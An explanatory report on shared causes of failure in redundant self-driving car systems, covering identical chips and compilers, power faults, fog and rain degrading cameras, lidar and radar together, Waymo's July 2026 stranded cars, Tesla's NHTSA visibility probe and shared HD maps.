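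The best evidence for treating agreement between networks as a sign of accuracy comes from averages over many images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used agreement to predict how well image classifiers would perform on unfamiliar collections. On two collections, the predicted and true rankings matched closely, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, even though the classifiers' confidence scores had become unreliable. A company could use agreement to predict which of its networks will perform best in a new city. That is much easier than determining whether the road ahead is clear at a given moment, because even the top-ranked network can share a blind spot with all the others.

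If developers have labelled test scenes, they can directly measure how often two networks give the same wrong answer. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) counts these errors separately from cases where both networks are wrong but give different answers. The shared errors are dangerous because a monitor that compares the two networks' outputs cannot detect them. The count includes only errors on the scenes tested, so a test set without an overturned lorry will not show whether both networks would miss one.

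## Shared chips, operating systems, build tools and electrical power

Separately written programs and separately trained networks still need processors, an operating system and electricity. If channels A and B get these from the same suppliers, one fault beneath the driving software can stop both computers or give both the same wrong result.

### What two matched processors can catch

Radiation or electrical interference can flip a bit inside a healthy processor and change the result of a calculation. Cars usually protect against this with lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs. *Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance* (2021) notes that chipmakers sell many single-chip versions, which are popular in the car industry because the industry is sensitive to cost.

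Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) built a version, described in *SafeLS*, in which both cores receive the same inputs but the second runs two or three clock cycles behind the first. The circuit delays the first core's outputs by the same number of cycles, compares them with the second core's and raises an alarm if they differ.

A disturbance in the clock signal or the power supply can reach both cores at once. If they were in exactly the same state, it could corrupt both in the same way, and the comparison would not detect the error. The delay of a few cycles between the cores should make their errors differ, so that the comparison can detect them.

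Lockstep detects when cores disagree but doesn't show which one is right. In an example from Sarraseca and colleagues, braking software runs every 50 milliseconds and has 200 milliseconds to reach a decision, so it can discard a doubtful result and calculate again. If the error keeps returning, channel A has to shut down and let channel B take over.

A design error in a chip defeats both lockstep and a second channel that uses the same chip. The best-known example is Intel's Pentium processor of 1994, which was missing five entries from a table it used for division. Any two Pentiums with the flaw gave the same wrong answer to the same division, so comparing their results would not have revealed the error. Intel estimated that the flaw affected one in 9 billion random divisions, so a processor doing a billion of them a second would make the error about every nine seconds.

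Manufacturing defects are less of a threat to redundancy, since they usually differ from chip to chip. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres have defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects at most 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, meaning that a program finishes normally but its output is wrong. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that Facebook, which began investigating the same problem in 2018, had found hundreds of such processors.

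The bad chips go wrong repeatedly. In Google's tests, known bad processors produced a median of about one wrong output per 1,200 hours of checking, and defective AI accelerators were slightly worse. If car chips were no better, a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis with two main chips each would contain about eight bad ones. With the cars running 16 hours a day, those eight would together produce a wrong output about every ten days. Car chips go through different tests, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a backup that takes over only when the main computer crashes is not enough.

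If two chips each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad and their defects are independent, both will be bad in one car per million. Judging by Google's figures, using the same chip model twice probably raises that rate only slightly. The rate of bad chips ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. By the formula Eckhardt and Lee used for programs, that much variation raises the chance of a bad pair by only about a quarter.

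A bad manufacturing lot could matter much more. Suppose all the bad chips come from one lot in 50, so 5% of the chips in those lots are bad. If A's and B's chips always come from the same lot, both are bad in 50 cars per million. Taking them from different lots brings this back to about one car per million, at almost no cost. Even in a car with two bad chips, the defects would have to corrupt the same decision at the same moment to defeat the comparison.

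Mitra and colleagues exclude design errors from all of these figures. They found that chip suppliers and their customers sometimes use tests that are too similar, so a defect that the supplier's tests miss may also get past the customer's.

### Operating systems, libraries and compilers

An operating system divides a computer's memory and processor time among its programs. Some cars use a hypervisor, a layer that lets several operating systems run on one chip. If A and B ran on one chip with only a hypervisor between them, a hypervisor crash would stop both. Separate chips prevent that, but if both run the same hypervisor, one event could still trigger the same bug in both copies.

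On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers around the world. Its software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole machine crashed when the software read the file. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could not stay on long enough to download a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. A company with a main server and a standby could lose both if both had received the file.

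A robotaxi company could avoid the same outcome by updating B's operating system some days after A's. The two channels would run different releases until then, so engineers would have to test that combination too.

Device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware, can fail in the same way. Faults in neural-network libraries are subtler. These libraries supply the routines that multiply a network's weights by its inputs, which a compiler translates into instructions for a particular chip. A routine that miscalculates for a certain image size can corrupt the output of two networks that use it, even if they share no training data.

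In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, described an error in a compiler for Google's AI chips. The error affected the step that selects the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. It was hard to reproduce because it depended on how many requests the chip was processing together, and it appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes to the program. Anthropic was also running its models on chips from Amazon and Nvidia, which use different compilers.

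Ordinary compilers have such errors too. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes turned a valid program into wrong machine code without a warning. Two separately written programs may not both contain the pattern that triggers a given bug, but they are more likely to if they use the same mathematical library or if the same tool generated part of their code.

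### Clocks, the internal network and cooling

A software counter that overflows can stop several computers at the same moment. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous operation. Each of the four main generators had its own control unit, but every unit had a software counter that overflowed after that time, so units switched on together would shut down together. The 248 days matches a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second and can reach about 2.1 billion.

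The interim remedy was to switch the power off periodically. In the robotaxi, restarting A and B on different days would keep a fault like this from stopping both at once, if each computer uses its own count.

A shared time signal removes that protection. Computers in a car usually take the time from one master clock so they can put sensor readings in order. If the master jumps forward by a second, both A and B may reject every new reading as too old. Each could check the signal against its own quartz clock, which drifts far too slowly to explain a one-second jump.

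The two channels also share the internal network, because both have to send commands to the same brakes and steering. A faulty device that transmits without pause can fill this network and block commands from both channels. A second cable helps only if the faulty device cannot transmit on both cables.

When a shared cooling pump stops, both computers heat up and slow down to prevent damage, so each camera frame takes longer to process. To pull over in time, the car must treat the rising temperature as a fault in both computers instead of waiting for one to fail.

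### One supplier or two

Companies publish little about what their main and backup computers have in common. Waymo's list of backup systems describes what the second computer does but does not name its processor or supplier. Tesla disclosed more in 2019, when it presented a self-driving computer with two identical Tesla-designed chips on one board, each with its own power supply. Hyperion 10, a driverless-vehicle design that Nvidia sells to carmakers, contains two of Nvidia's Thor computers. In both cases, the two chips share any design error.

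Airbus and Boeing mixed processor types, but Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, explains that carmakers can't simply copy aircraft designs, mainly because of the cost. Cars also need to tolerate only single faults, since they can usually reach a safe state faster and more easily than aircraft can. An error in a chip that both channels use is a single fault, so a car must survive it to meet that standard.

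Using a second supplier adds work and makes testing harder. The company needs another operating system, or at least other drivers, as well as another compiler and another set of safety documents. Engineers also have to write and check the code that passes data between two unlike computers, and both computers then depend on that code. If the company fits one supplier's computers to half of its cars and the other's to the rest, each platform gets half of the test distance. If every car has both, each platform runs on every kilometre, but the backup computer is seldom in command, so faults in its stopping manoeuvre may stay hidden for a long time.

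If a design error in the usual platform stops a channel once in 100 million kilometres, two identical channels, A and B, stop together at that rate. If B instead uses a less mature platform that fails five times as often, and one in ten of A's design errors also affects B, both channels stop together about once in a billion kilometres, a tenth as often. But at least one channel fails about six times per 100 million kilometres instead of once, and each failure means an unplanned stop.

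The trade-off looks worthwhile if the stops are safe, but its value depends on the assumed overlap. Nobody outside the chip companies can easily check that assumption. Two suppliers may license the same processor core or use the same factory. The Spectre security flaw, which researchers disclosed in 2018, affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm because all three used a similar method to speed up programs.

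A simpler B would reduce the cost. If B only has to follow the lane and brake, it may fit on a small lockstep processor from another maker, with a small operating system that engineers can examine thoroughly. This would give A and B different chips, operating systems and compilers without the need to build the whole driving system twice.

### One voltage fault in the two-channel car

Suppose computers A and B have separate fuses and wires but share one converter, which steps the drive battery's high voltage down to 12 volts for the electronics. Each computer needs at least 9 volts and stores enough charge to run for 5 milliseconds if the supply drops below that. The table shows what happens when the converter develops a fault while the car is travelling at 100 km/h. The numbers are invented, but the order of events is realistic.

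| Time after the fault | A and B both depend on the converter | B also has a battery and an isolating switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supply falls from 12 to 7 volts on both feeds | The supply falls from 12 to 7 volts on both feeds |
| 1 ms | Both computers run on stored charge | The switch cuts B off from the converter, and its battery takes over |
| 5 ms | A and B restart | Only A restarts |
| 0.1 s | Neither channel controls the car | B begins a safe stop |
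| 20 s | Both finish restarting, up to 550 metres further on | The car is at rest |

Two fuses don't help here, because a fuse responds to too much current, not to low voltage. The switch helps only if it opens within 5 milliseconds. The controllers for the backup brakes and steering also have to be on B's side of the switch, or B will send commands to equipment that has no power. If the converter instead supplies 20 volts, it could permanently damage both computers before a slow switch opens.

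Current from both computers usually returns through the car's metal body, which serves as the electrical ground. If A and B share one ground connection and it corrodes, the voltage at both can shift, even when each has its own battery. B uses its battery only when the converter fails, so the battery can wear out unnoticed. The car therefore has to test it regularly under load.

Recalls show that such faults occur in ordinary cars. In November 2024 Hyundai recalled 145,235 electric vehicles in the United States because a charging unit could fail and stop recharging the 12-volt battery, and the car could then lose drive power. In January 2025 Tesla recalled about 239,000 cars because their computer could short-circuit while powering up and cut off the rear-view camera image. Human drivers were the fallback in these cars. In a robotaxi with two channels, each with its own small battery, a charging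 unit failure like Hyundai's would let both batteries run down, but the car would have some warning.

### The cars that ran flat on 4 July 2026

A power shortage can also disable many cars on the same evening, even when no part has failed. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for Independence Day celebrations that included fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed, which made it harder to leave the area. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stuck in traffic after the celebrations. Crews had to tow some of them.

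Waymo explained the incident through the press. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, noted four days later that the company had not addressed it on its own channels. A spokesperson blamed severe congestion, crowds and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some cars drove away once the traffic cleared, while others ran out of charge as they idled. NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that Waymo was reviewing the incidents.

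The number of flat batteries is unclear. Waymo's statement said traffic had disrupted the operations of "several" vehicles, and Clark says around a dozen were affected. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports more than 30 cars stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks. These figures may count different things, since a car could be stuck for hours and still have charge left.

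Congestion alone doesn't explain why cars ran out of charge. The Jaguar I-PACE, which makes up much of the fleet, has a battery of about 90 kilowatt-hours. If the computers, sensors and air conditioning together drew 4 kilowatts, a full battery would last about 22 hours, and three hours in traffic would use 13% of it. Either the cars that ran out were already low on charge, or they drew much more power. At 4 kilowatts, a car that joined the jam with 10% charge would have lasted a little over two hours.

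The battery reserve is therefore as much a shared cause of failure as the traffic. If every car heads for a charger at the same battery level, one long jam can catch all the cars just above that level. The newer Ojai model, which is also all-electric according to a Waymo filing with California's utilities regulator, will not change this by itself. It would help to send cars to crowded events only with ample charge and to switch off equipment that a stationary car doesn't need.

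A second channel would not have kept these cars moving, because A and B ultimately draw on the same battery. The cars were already stopped, so losing power was less dangerous than it would have been at speed, and Waymo reported no injuries. However, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that stationary autonomous vehicles had stopped traffic and trapped the city's shuttle buses.

Once a car's battery is dead, someone has to move the car, and tow trucks have to get through the same traffic. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie's letter also said that the manual overrides meant for public-safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed. He asked for a working override and for proof that autonomous vehicles can cope with large incidents.

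## Weather and light that degrade cameras, lidar and radar together

Channels A and B can have different programs, chips and batteries, but their sensors detect the road through the same air. Builders combine cameras, lidar and radar partly because conditions that blind one type of sensor may leave the others working. Low sun, for example, can ruin a camera image while lidar and radar work almost normally. But fog weakens cameras and lidar together, and wet snow can impair all three.

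### How fog weakens a camera and a lidar at once

A camera collects light from the scene and picks out a pedestrian by contrast, the difference in brightness between the person and the background. Fog droplets scatter some of that light away and scatter other light into the lens, which lays a grey veil over the picture. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining contrast, so over a distance d:

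share of contrast left = exp(−σd)

The extinction coefficient σ measures how strongly the air scatters and absorbs light. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which only 5% of the light gets through, which makes σ about 3/V. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, σ is about 0.06 per metre, and a camera gets 5% of the normal contrast from an object 50 metres away.

A lidar supplies its own light, but each pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share of the return that survives is exp(−2σd), where σ is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the target. At 50 metres, this is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Possenti and colleagues use the same two-way law to simulate fog in lidar data, but define visibility by a contrast of 2%. If the 50-metre visibility were defined that way, the camera would keep 2% of the contrast at that distance and the lidar 0.04% of its return.

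The coefficient σ is nearly the same for cameras and lidar because a typical fog droplet, about a hundredth of a millimetre across, is roughly ten times the wavelength of a lidar pulse and more than ten times that of visible light. A car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a droplet, and pass through fog almost undisturbed. The table gives the share of the clear-air signal that remains when visibility is 50 metres. The radar column assumes half a gram of water per cubic metre of air, which is typical of fog this thick.

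| Distance to the object | Camera contrast | Lidar return | Radar echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% | 99% |
| 26 m | 21% | 4% | 98% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 96% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 93% |

A lidar can often detect an object from a very weak return, but fog can still greatly reduce its range. If a lidar can just detect a pedestrian 200 metres away in clear air, the return from 50 metres would be 16 times as strong, because it weakens with the square of the distance. Fog that makes the 50-metre return 400 times weaker would cut the lidar's range to about 31 metres. A car needs about 26 metres to stop from 30 mph, so this leaves almost no margin at that speed and none at higher speeds. Droplets close to the lidar also reflect light, and the software may mistake these reflections for objects.

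Fog makes camera and lidar failures dependent even if nothing else connects them. Suppose a car encounters 1 in every 200 pedestrians in dense fog, where the camera and the lidar each miss 20% of pedestrians. In other weather each misses 0.1%, and within each kind of weather their misses are independent. Both sensors then miss the same pedestrian about 201 times in a million, 200 of them in fog. Each sensor misses about 0.2% of pedestrians overall, so if their misses were independent overall, both would miss the same pedestrian only about 4 times in a million. Eckhardt and Lee's model of program failures works the same way, with hard inputs in place of bad weather.

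### What degrades a radar

Raindrops are much closer in size to a radar's wavelength than fog droplets are, so they weaken its signal more. The standard formula that Possenti and colleagues use for rain gives a loss of about 11 decibels per kilometre in a downpour of 25 millimetres an hour. An echo from 100 metres away then loses about 40% of its power. Because radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, this loss shortens a detection range of 100 metres only to about 89 metres. Light weakens at a broadly similar rate in such rain, so the falling drops moderately degrade all three types of sensor.

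A continuous film of water a fifth of a millimetre thick on a radar's cover absorbs roughly 70% of the outgoing power and 70% of the returning echo. Less than a tenth of the echo's usual strength remains, which roughly halves the radar's range. Dry snow and ice absorb far less, but a thick, uneven or melting layer can bend or block the beam.

Radar also has trouble in good weather. Metal barriers and tunnel walls reflect its signal along indirect paths, which creates ghost objects, and echoes from the surroundings (clutter) can hide real ones. Its resolution is low too. *TransCAR* (2023) found that the radars in the nuScenes training set missed 36% of labelled cars and 78% of labelled pedestrians, mainly because a car radar covers a narrow vertical angle and its wide beams cannot pick out small objects. Newer radars that also measure height should do better, and *TransCAR* suggests that mounting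 the radar on the roof might help.

The next table combines these effects. The last column is a judgement based on the physics and assumes that the sensors are otherwise working properly.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | What tends to fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | Loses contrast | Loses range, sees false points nearby | Almost unaffected | Camera and lidar |
| Heavy rain or spray | Drops blur the image | Weaker returns, false points from spray | Weaker echoes, worse with a wet cover | Camera and lidar, sometimes all three |
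| Dry falling snow | Flakes hide objects | Flakes return false points | Little affected | Camera and lidar |
| Wet snow, ice or mud on the covers | Blocked view | Blocked beam | Weakened or bent beam | All three |
| Low sun | Glare | Slightly more noise | Unaffected | Cameras facing the sun |
| Darkness | Dim, noisy image | Unaffected | Unaffected | Cameras |
| Tunnels and metal barriers | Poor exposure at tunnel exits | Little affected | Ghost objects and clutter | Radars |

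A second sensor of the same type adds little protection in any of these conditions. If channels A and B both have forward cameras, low sun dazzles both sets. B avoids that problem if it uses lidar and radar instead of cameras, but in dense fog it has to rely mainly on its radar, and a radar like those on the nuScenes cars would miss most pedestrians.

### Fusion tests in real bad weather

Many robustness tests degrade images artificially, as Zhou and colleagues did with deliberate perturbations. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) instead used K-Radar, a dataset of real drives in fog, rain, sleet and snow. They added a camera to each of two existing networks that fuse lidar and radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF.

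K-Radar contains 58 drives. The camera image was clear in 21, partly obscured in 28, and completely obscured by snow, rain or fog in the other nine. The table gives average precision for detecting saloon cars seen from above, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Network and sensors | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with a camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
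| L4DR with a camera and reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with a camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with a camera and reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

Simply adding a camera raised scores when the image was clear and lowered them when weather obscured it. Across all drives, it raised L4DR's score by only 0.3 points and 3D-LRF's by 1.2. The networks kept using image data even when the image contained nothing useful.

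The researchers' remedy is the reliability map, which rates each part of the image so that the network can suppress the parts with low ratings. They trained it by labelling whole images as clean or obscured and having the network compare image features with lidar and radar features from the same places. The full method raised L4DR's overall score from 78.6 to 82.0, but the score fell to 76.4 when the network learned the ratings only from its success at detecting cars.

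Even a good reliability map can only make the network ignore a useless camera. In the nine drives with a fully obscured image, it restored the scores to about what lidar and radar achieved without the camera. Those lidar–radar scores were 18 points lower for L4DR and 30 points lower for 3D-LRF than in the drives with a clear image, so the lidar and radar seem to have got worse in the same weather that obscured the camera. The comparison is rough because the drives took place on different roads and in different traffic. For example, L4DR's lidar–radar version scored higher in fog (89.7) than in normal weather (76.8), presumably because the fog scenes were easier.

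In another test, Park and colleagues added lidar to a network that used a camera and radar. Its score rose from 66.3 to 87.1 in fog, but only from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow. Lidar still helped in the fog on these drives, but that fog may have been thinner than in the 50-metre example.

Average precision does not measure how often the camera, lidar and radar all miss the same car, and no one appears to have published that count for bad weather. Cao and colleagues came closest by comparing a camera detector and a lidar detector object by object, but they left out radar.

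Some developers have filled this gap by assuming that failures are independent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for two separate channels, one of them using only radar and lidar, and multiplies their failure probabilities. The result is 4 joint failures in 10 billion cases, which it describes as 50,000 times better than a human driver. These figures imply that each channel alone fails in 2 cases in 100,000, about as often as a human. If the channels' errors had a correlation of 0.01, the pair would be only about 100 times better than a human.

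Separate channels are a sensible design, because a car that fuses all its sensor data may not cope with mud on one camera. But calculating the channels' combined reliability requires a measured correlation between their failures. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not carry over directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar, but they also say developers cannot assume that these sensors fail independently.

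### Healthy sensors that no longer fit together

Possenti and colleagues reviewed sensor faults and sorted them by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations they call synergistic. They consider it fairly reasonable to assume independence for an isolated condition, such as a camera facing the sun, but think the assumption can fail for calibration, software and synergistic faults.

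Calibration includes measuring where each sensor sits and which way it points. The fusion software uses these values to match the camera image to the lidar points. If a knock turns the camera by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears to move 0.9 metres sideways, more than the width of a pedestrian. The camera still takes sharp pictures and the lidar still measures accurate distances, so each passes its own checks. But the fused network may put the pedestrian in the wrong place or fail to match the image with the points. Giving one sensor more weight than the other does not correct the mismatch.

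Timing errors have a similar effect. Possenti and colleagues built a toolkit that inserts faults into recorded data, including delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for cameras and lidar and 0.25 to 2 seconds for radar. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds and 11 metres in 0.8 seconds. The toolkit can also make a camera repeat its last good frame, so the software receives a clear but outdated image.

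Calibration errors can affect both channels, A and B. Heat can make lidar and radar calibration drift, and a workshop that misplaces its calibration target will misalign every sensor it adjusts. Software can tolerate small errors. Park and colleagues' network searches for the best match within a window of five by five image cells around the expected position. This search raised the two networks' scores by 1.8 and 0.5 points. With a window of seven by seven, both did worse than with no search, because the larger window led to wrong matches.

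Synergistic faults combine a weakness in the car with a condition outside it. A small crack lets moisture into a camera lens, where it condenses and scatters light. A worn lidar scanner in fog produces moving blind spots that look like ordinary variation in the scene. Heat bends a radar's housing and shifts its beam, so ghost objects appear in different places as the temperature changes. A monitor designed to find one fault at a time may miss all of these.

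The taxonomy helps engineers decide what to test, but it does not give the frequency of these faults, because its combinations come from pairing known single faults rather than from records of failures on the road. The accompanying toolkit has 94 fault routines, which process the camera, lidar and radar data separately. Its severity levels are not calibrated against measurements, so "severe" fog in the camera data may not match "severe" fog in the lidar data. Anyone who wants to measure how often one fog bank defeats all three sensors would first have to make the severity levels consistent across them.

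### Cleaning, monitoring and limits on operation

Washers, wipers and heaters can remove mud, ice and water from sensor covers, but not fog from the air. If sensor sets A and B share one tank of washer fluid and the tank runs dry on a slushy road, both will get dirty together.

A car can look for degraded sensors by comparing them with each other. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulated car. The monitor compares four outputs in six pairs: the lidar, camera and radar detections and the fused result. If mud covers the camera, the comparisons involving the camera should fail while the one between lidar and radar passes, which makes the faulty sensor easy to identify. In dense fog, the camera and the lidar may both miss a stopped car that the radar detects. A simple majority rule would then wrongly identify the radar as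 faulty.

*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) presents a method for identifying the faulty sensor in simulated networks of roadside sensors, "assuming single failures". The method combines data from all the sensors to calculate the probability that an object exists, and records how often each sensor misses objects. It therefore records no miss if fog hides an object from every sensor.

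A better check for fog is to measure how far the sensors can detect objects, rather than whether they agree. For example, the car could compare lidar returns from the road surface and known signs with the returns expected on a clear day. If they fade at a shorter distance than expected, the car can slow down until it can stop within the range its sensors still cover. This kind of check needs suitable targets, so a car on an empty stretch of road may detect the loss of range late.

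Operators can avoid the problem by keeping cars off the road in bad weather. In the earlier example, a car that never drove in dense fog would avoid 200 of the 201 joint misses per million pedestrians. Waymo set such limits as an interim measure after one of its cars drove into a flooded road.

Forecasts often miss local fog banks, and a car that enters one at speed has to respond with sensors already degraded. Stopping is risky too, because drivers behind may not see the car. Fog can also force a company to withdraw its whole fleet from an area at once. Snow also covers the lane markings and landmarks that cars use to work out their position.

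### Tesla and driving with cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system now relies on cameras alone. It is a Level 2 system, so the human driver is the fallback. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, argues that additional sensors can reduce safety because the computer has to choose which readings to use when the sensors conflict.

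The K-Radar tests partly support him, since adding a sensor made detection worse in some conditions. But that sensor was the camera, and adding lidar to a camera and radar helped a great deal, so the tests favour fusing sensors carefully over removing them.

One safety investigation of camera-only driving also ended fairly favorably. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

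The evidence on poor visibility is less favourable. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, on 18 March 2026. The investigation now covers 3,203,754 cars (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

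The alleged defect is a failure to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver in time, not the absence of radar. A camera-only car with an attentive driver could be acceptable in fog if it handed over early enough. Recognising poor visibility is harder with cameras alone, because the images used for driving are also the main evidence that the view is poor. If a thin haze hides a distant car, the picture may look like an empty road. A radar detection in the same place would be evidence that the picture was incomplete.

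In June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, Tesla began work on an update to improve the warnings. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

In a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for test results on photon counting and for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla's changes to reduce false braking in poor visibility had caused the system to miss more real hazards. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August.

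The investigation was still open in early December, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article from a Chinese motoring column. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that NHTSA is also examining whether six more crashes are related.

The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is hard to interpret. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it has not published how far the cars drove with FSD in fog, dust or glare. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a fair comparison with cars that have radar would also need that mileage broken down by visibility.

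## Dependence on a shared map and position estimate

A stored map is a useful supplement to the sensors because fog, darkness and glare do not degrade it. But channels A and B of the imaginary robotaxi will normally load the same map, and they may also share one estimate of the car's position. An error in either can cause errors in both channels, even when every camera, lidar and radar is working correctly.

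### What the map holds and how the car finds its place on it

A high-definition (HD) map records the fixed parts of the road to within centimetres. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) lists lane boundaries, centrelines, road markings, signs, poles and the positions of traffic lights. The map also holds facts that sensors can't easily supply, such as that a vehicle approaching from a side street has a stop sign, or that a dip in the kerb leads to a shop shutter and not a driveway (Waymo, 2020). Waymo's staff first drive each street manually to scan it with lidar, then add features such as lane lines and speed limits, and test the map before the fleet receives it.

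To use the map, the car has to know where it is. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) gives the accuracy of satellite positioning alone as 1 to 5 metres under open sky. A US freeway lane is only 3.6 metres wide. Corrections from ground stations can reduce the error to centimetres. Inertial sensors and wheel-rotation counters measure how far the car has moved since its last good position, but their small errors add up.

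The car can also compare live lidar or camera data with the map and shift its assumed position until the two line up. A filter then combines all these sources, giving more weight to those that seem more certain. According to *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Joint Localization, Perception, and Prediction* (Phillips, Martinez et al., 2021), matching against the map typically carries the most weight. The position estimate therefore depends on the map, and a wrong map entry can pull the match to the wrong place.

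### How half a metre spreads through the system

The table shows how much room a car 2 metres wide has left in its lane if the position estimate is wrong by half a metre sideways. Both the lane widths and the car width, which is for a standard SUV, come from a paper by Reid and colleagues.

| Lane | Gap on each side when centred | Gap on the tighter side after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, 3.6 m | 0.80 m | 0.30 m |
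| Local street, 3.0 m | 0.50 m | None |
| Narrow residential street, 2.7 m | 0.35 m | 0.15 m over the line |

Reid and colleagues set the largest tolerable sideways position error at 0.57 metres on freeways and 0.29 metres on local streets, and want the car to exceed it no more than about once in 100 million hours. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) proposes that the limit could also depend on what lies beside the lane, since drifting onto an empty hard shoulder is less dangerous than drifting towards another lane of traffic.

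If the position estimate is half a metre to the right of the car's true position on a two-way street where traffic keeps right, the car steers to what it calculates as the centre of the mapped lane and ends up half a metre too close to oncoming traffic. Its sensors correctly measure the distance to a pedestrian who has stepped 30 centimetres off the right-hand kerb, but the software adds that measurement to the wrong position and places her on the pavement, 20 centimetres from the kerb edge. The prediction software may then classify her as waiting, which makes the planner less likely to slow the car. If the car pulls over, it stops half a metre further out in traffic than intended.

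The measured distance to the pedestrian remains correct, so a planner that brakes for anything in its path can still avoid her. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, similarly notes that a collision may require both a position error and a failure to avoid the obstacle. Such braking is mainly insufficient when the car relies on the map to decide what an object will do or where the road ends. In the Cruise crash, for example, a mislabelled lane edge on the map contributed to a needless pullover.

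If channels A and B share a position estimate and it is wrong, they make the same mistake and their commands agree. Giving B its own estimate protects against a fault in A's localization, but not against a wrong map. If a road crew repaints a lane half a metre to one side and nobody updates the map, both channels can estimate their position to within a centimetre and still steer the vehicle half a metre off the new centreline.

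A shared position estimate also limits how much the second channel can help. If each channel fails in 1 case in 10,000, as before, and the shared estimate is dangerously wrong in 1 case in a million, the pair fails about a hundred times as often as two independent channels would. A beta factor of 1% has the same effect.

Phillips and colleagues measured how position errors affect a driving system by shifting or rotating the position estimate given to its lidar-based perception network and planner in 1,858 recorded drives of 25 seconds each. Errors of up to 25 centimetres or half a degree made little difference. Shifts of up to 80 centimetres lowered the detection score by about 2 points out of 100, while rotations of up to 3 degrees lowered it by about 7. Rotations also caused more collisions than shifts did, presumably because the error they cause grows with distance from the vehicle.

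In one of their simulations, an error of 10 centimetres and 1.5 degrees was enough to cause a crash. The car veered into the opposite lane and hit an oncoming vehicle that was hidden behind another car when the plan was made. However, the planner ran only once, and the simulated car followed that plan for five seconds without correcting it. A real car replans many times a second and might have stopped. On the other hand, the researchers counted only collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, so hitting a kerb or a pole would not have raised the collision rate.

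### The utility pole in Phoenix

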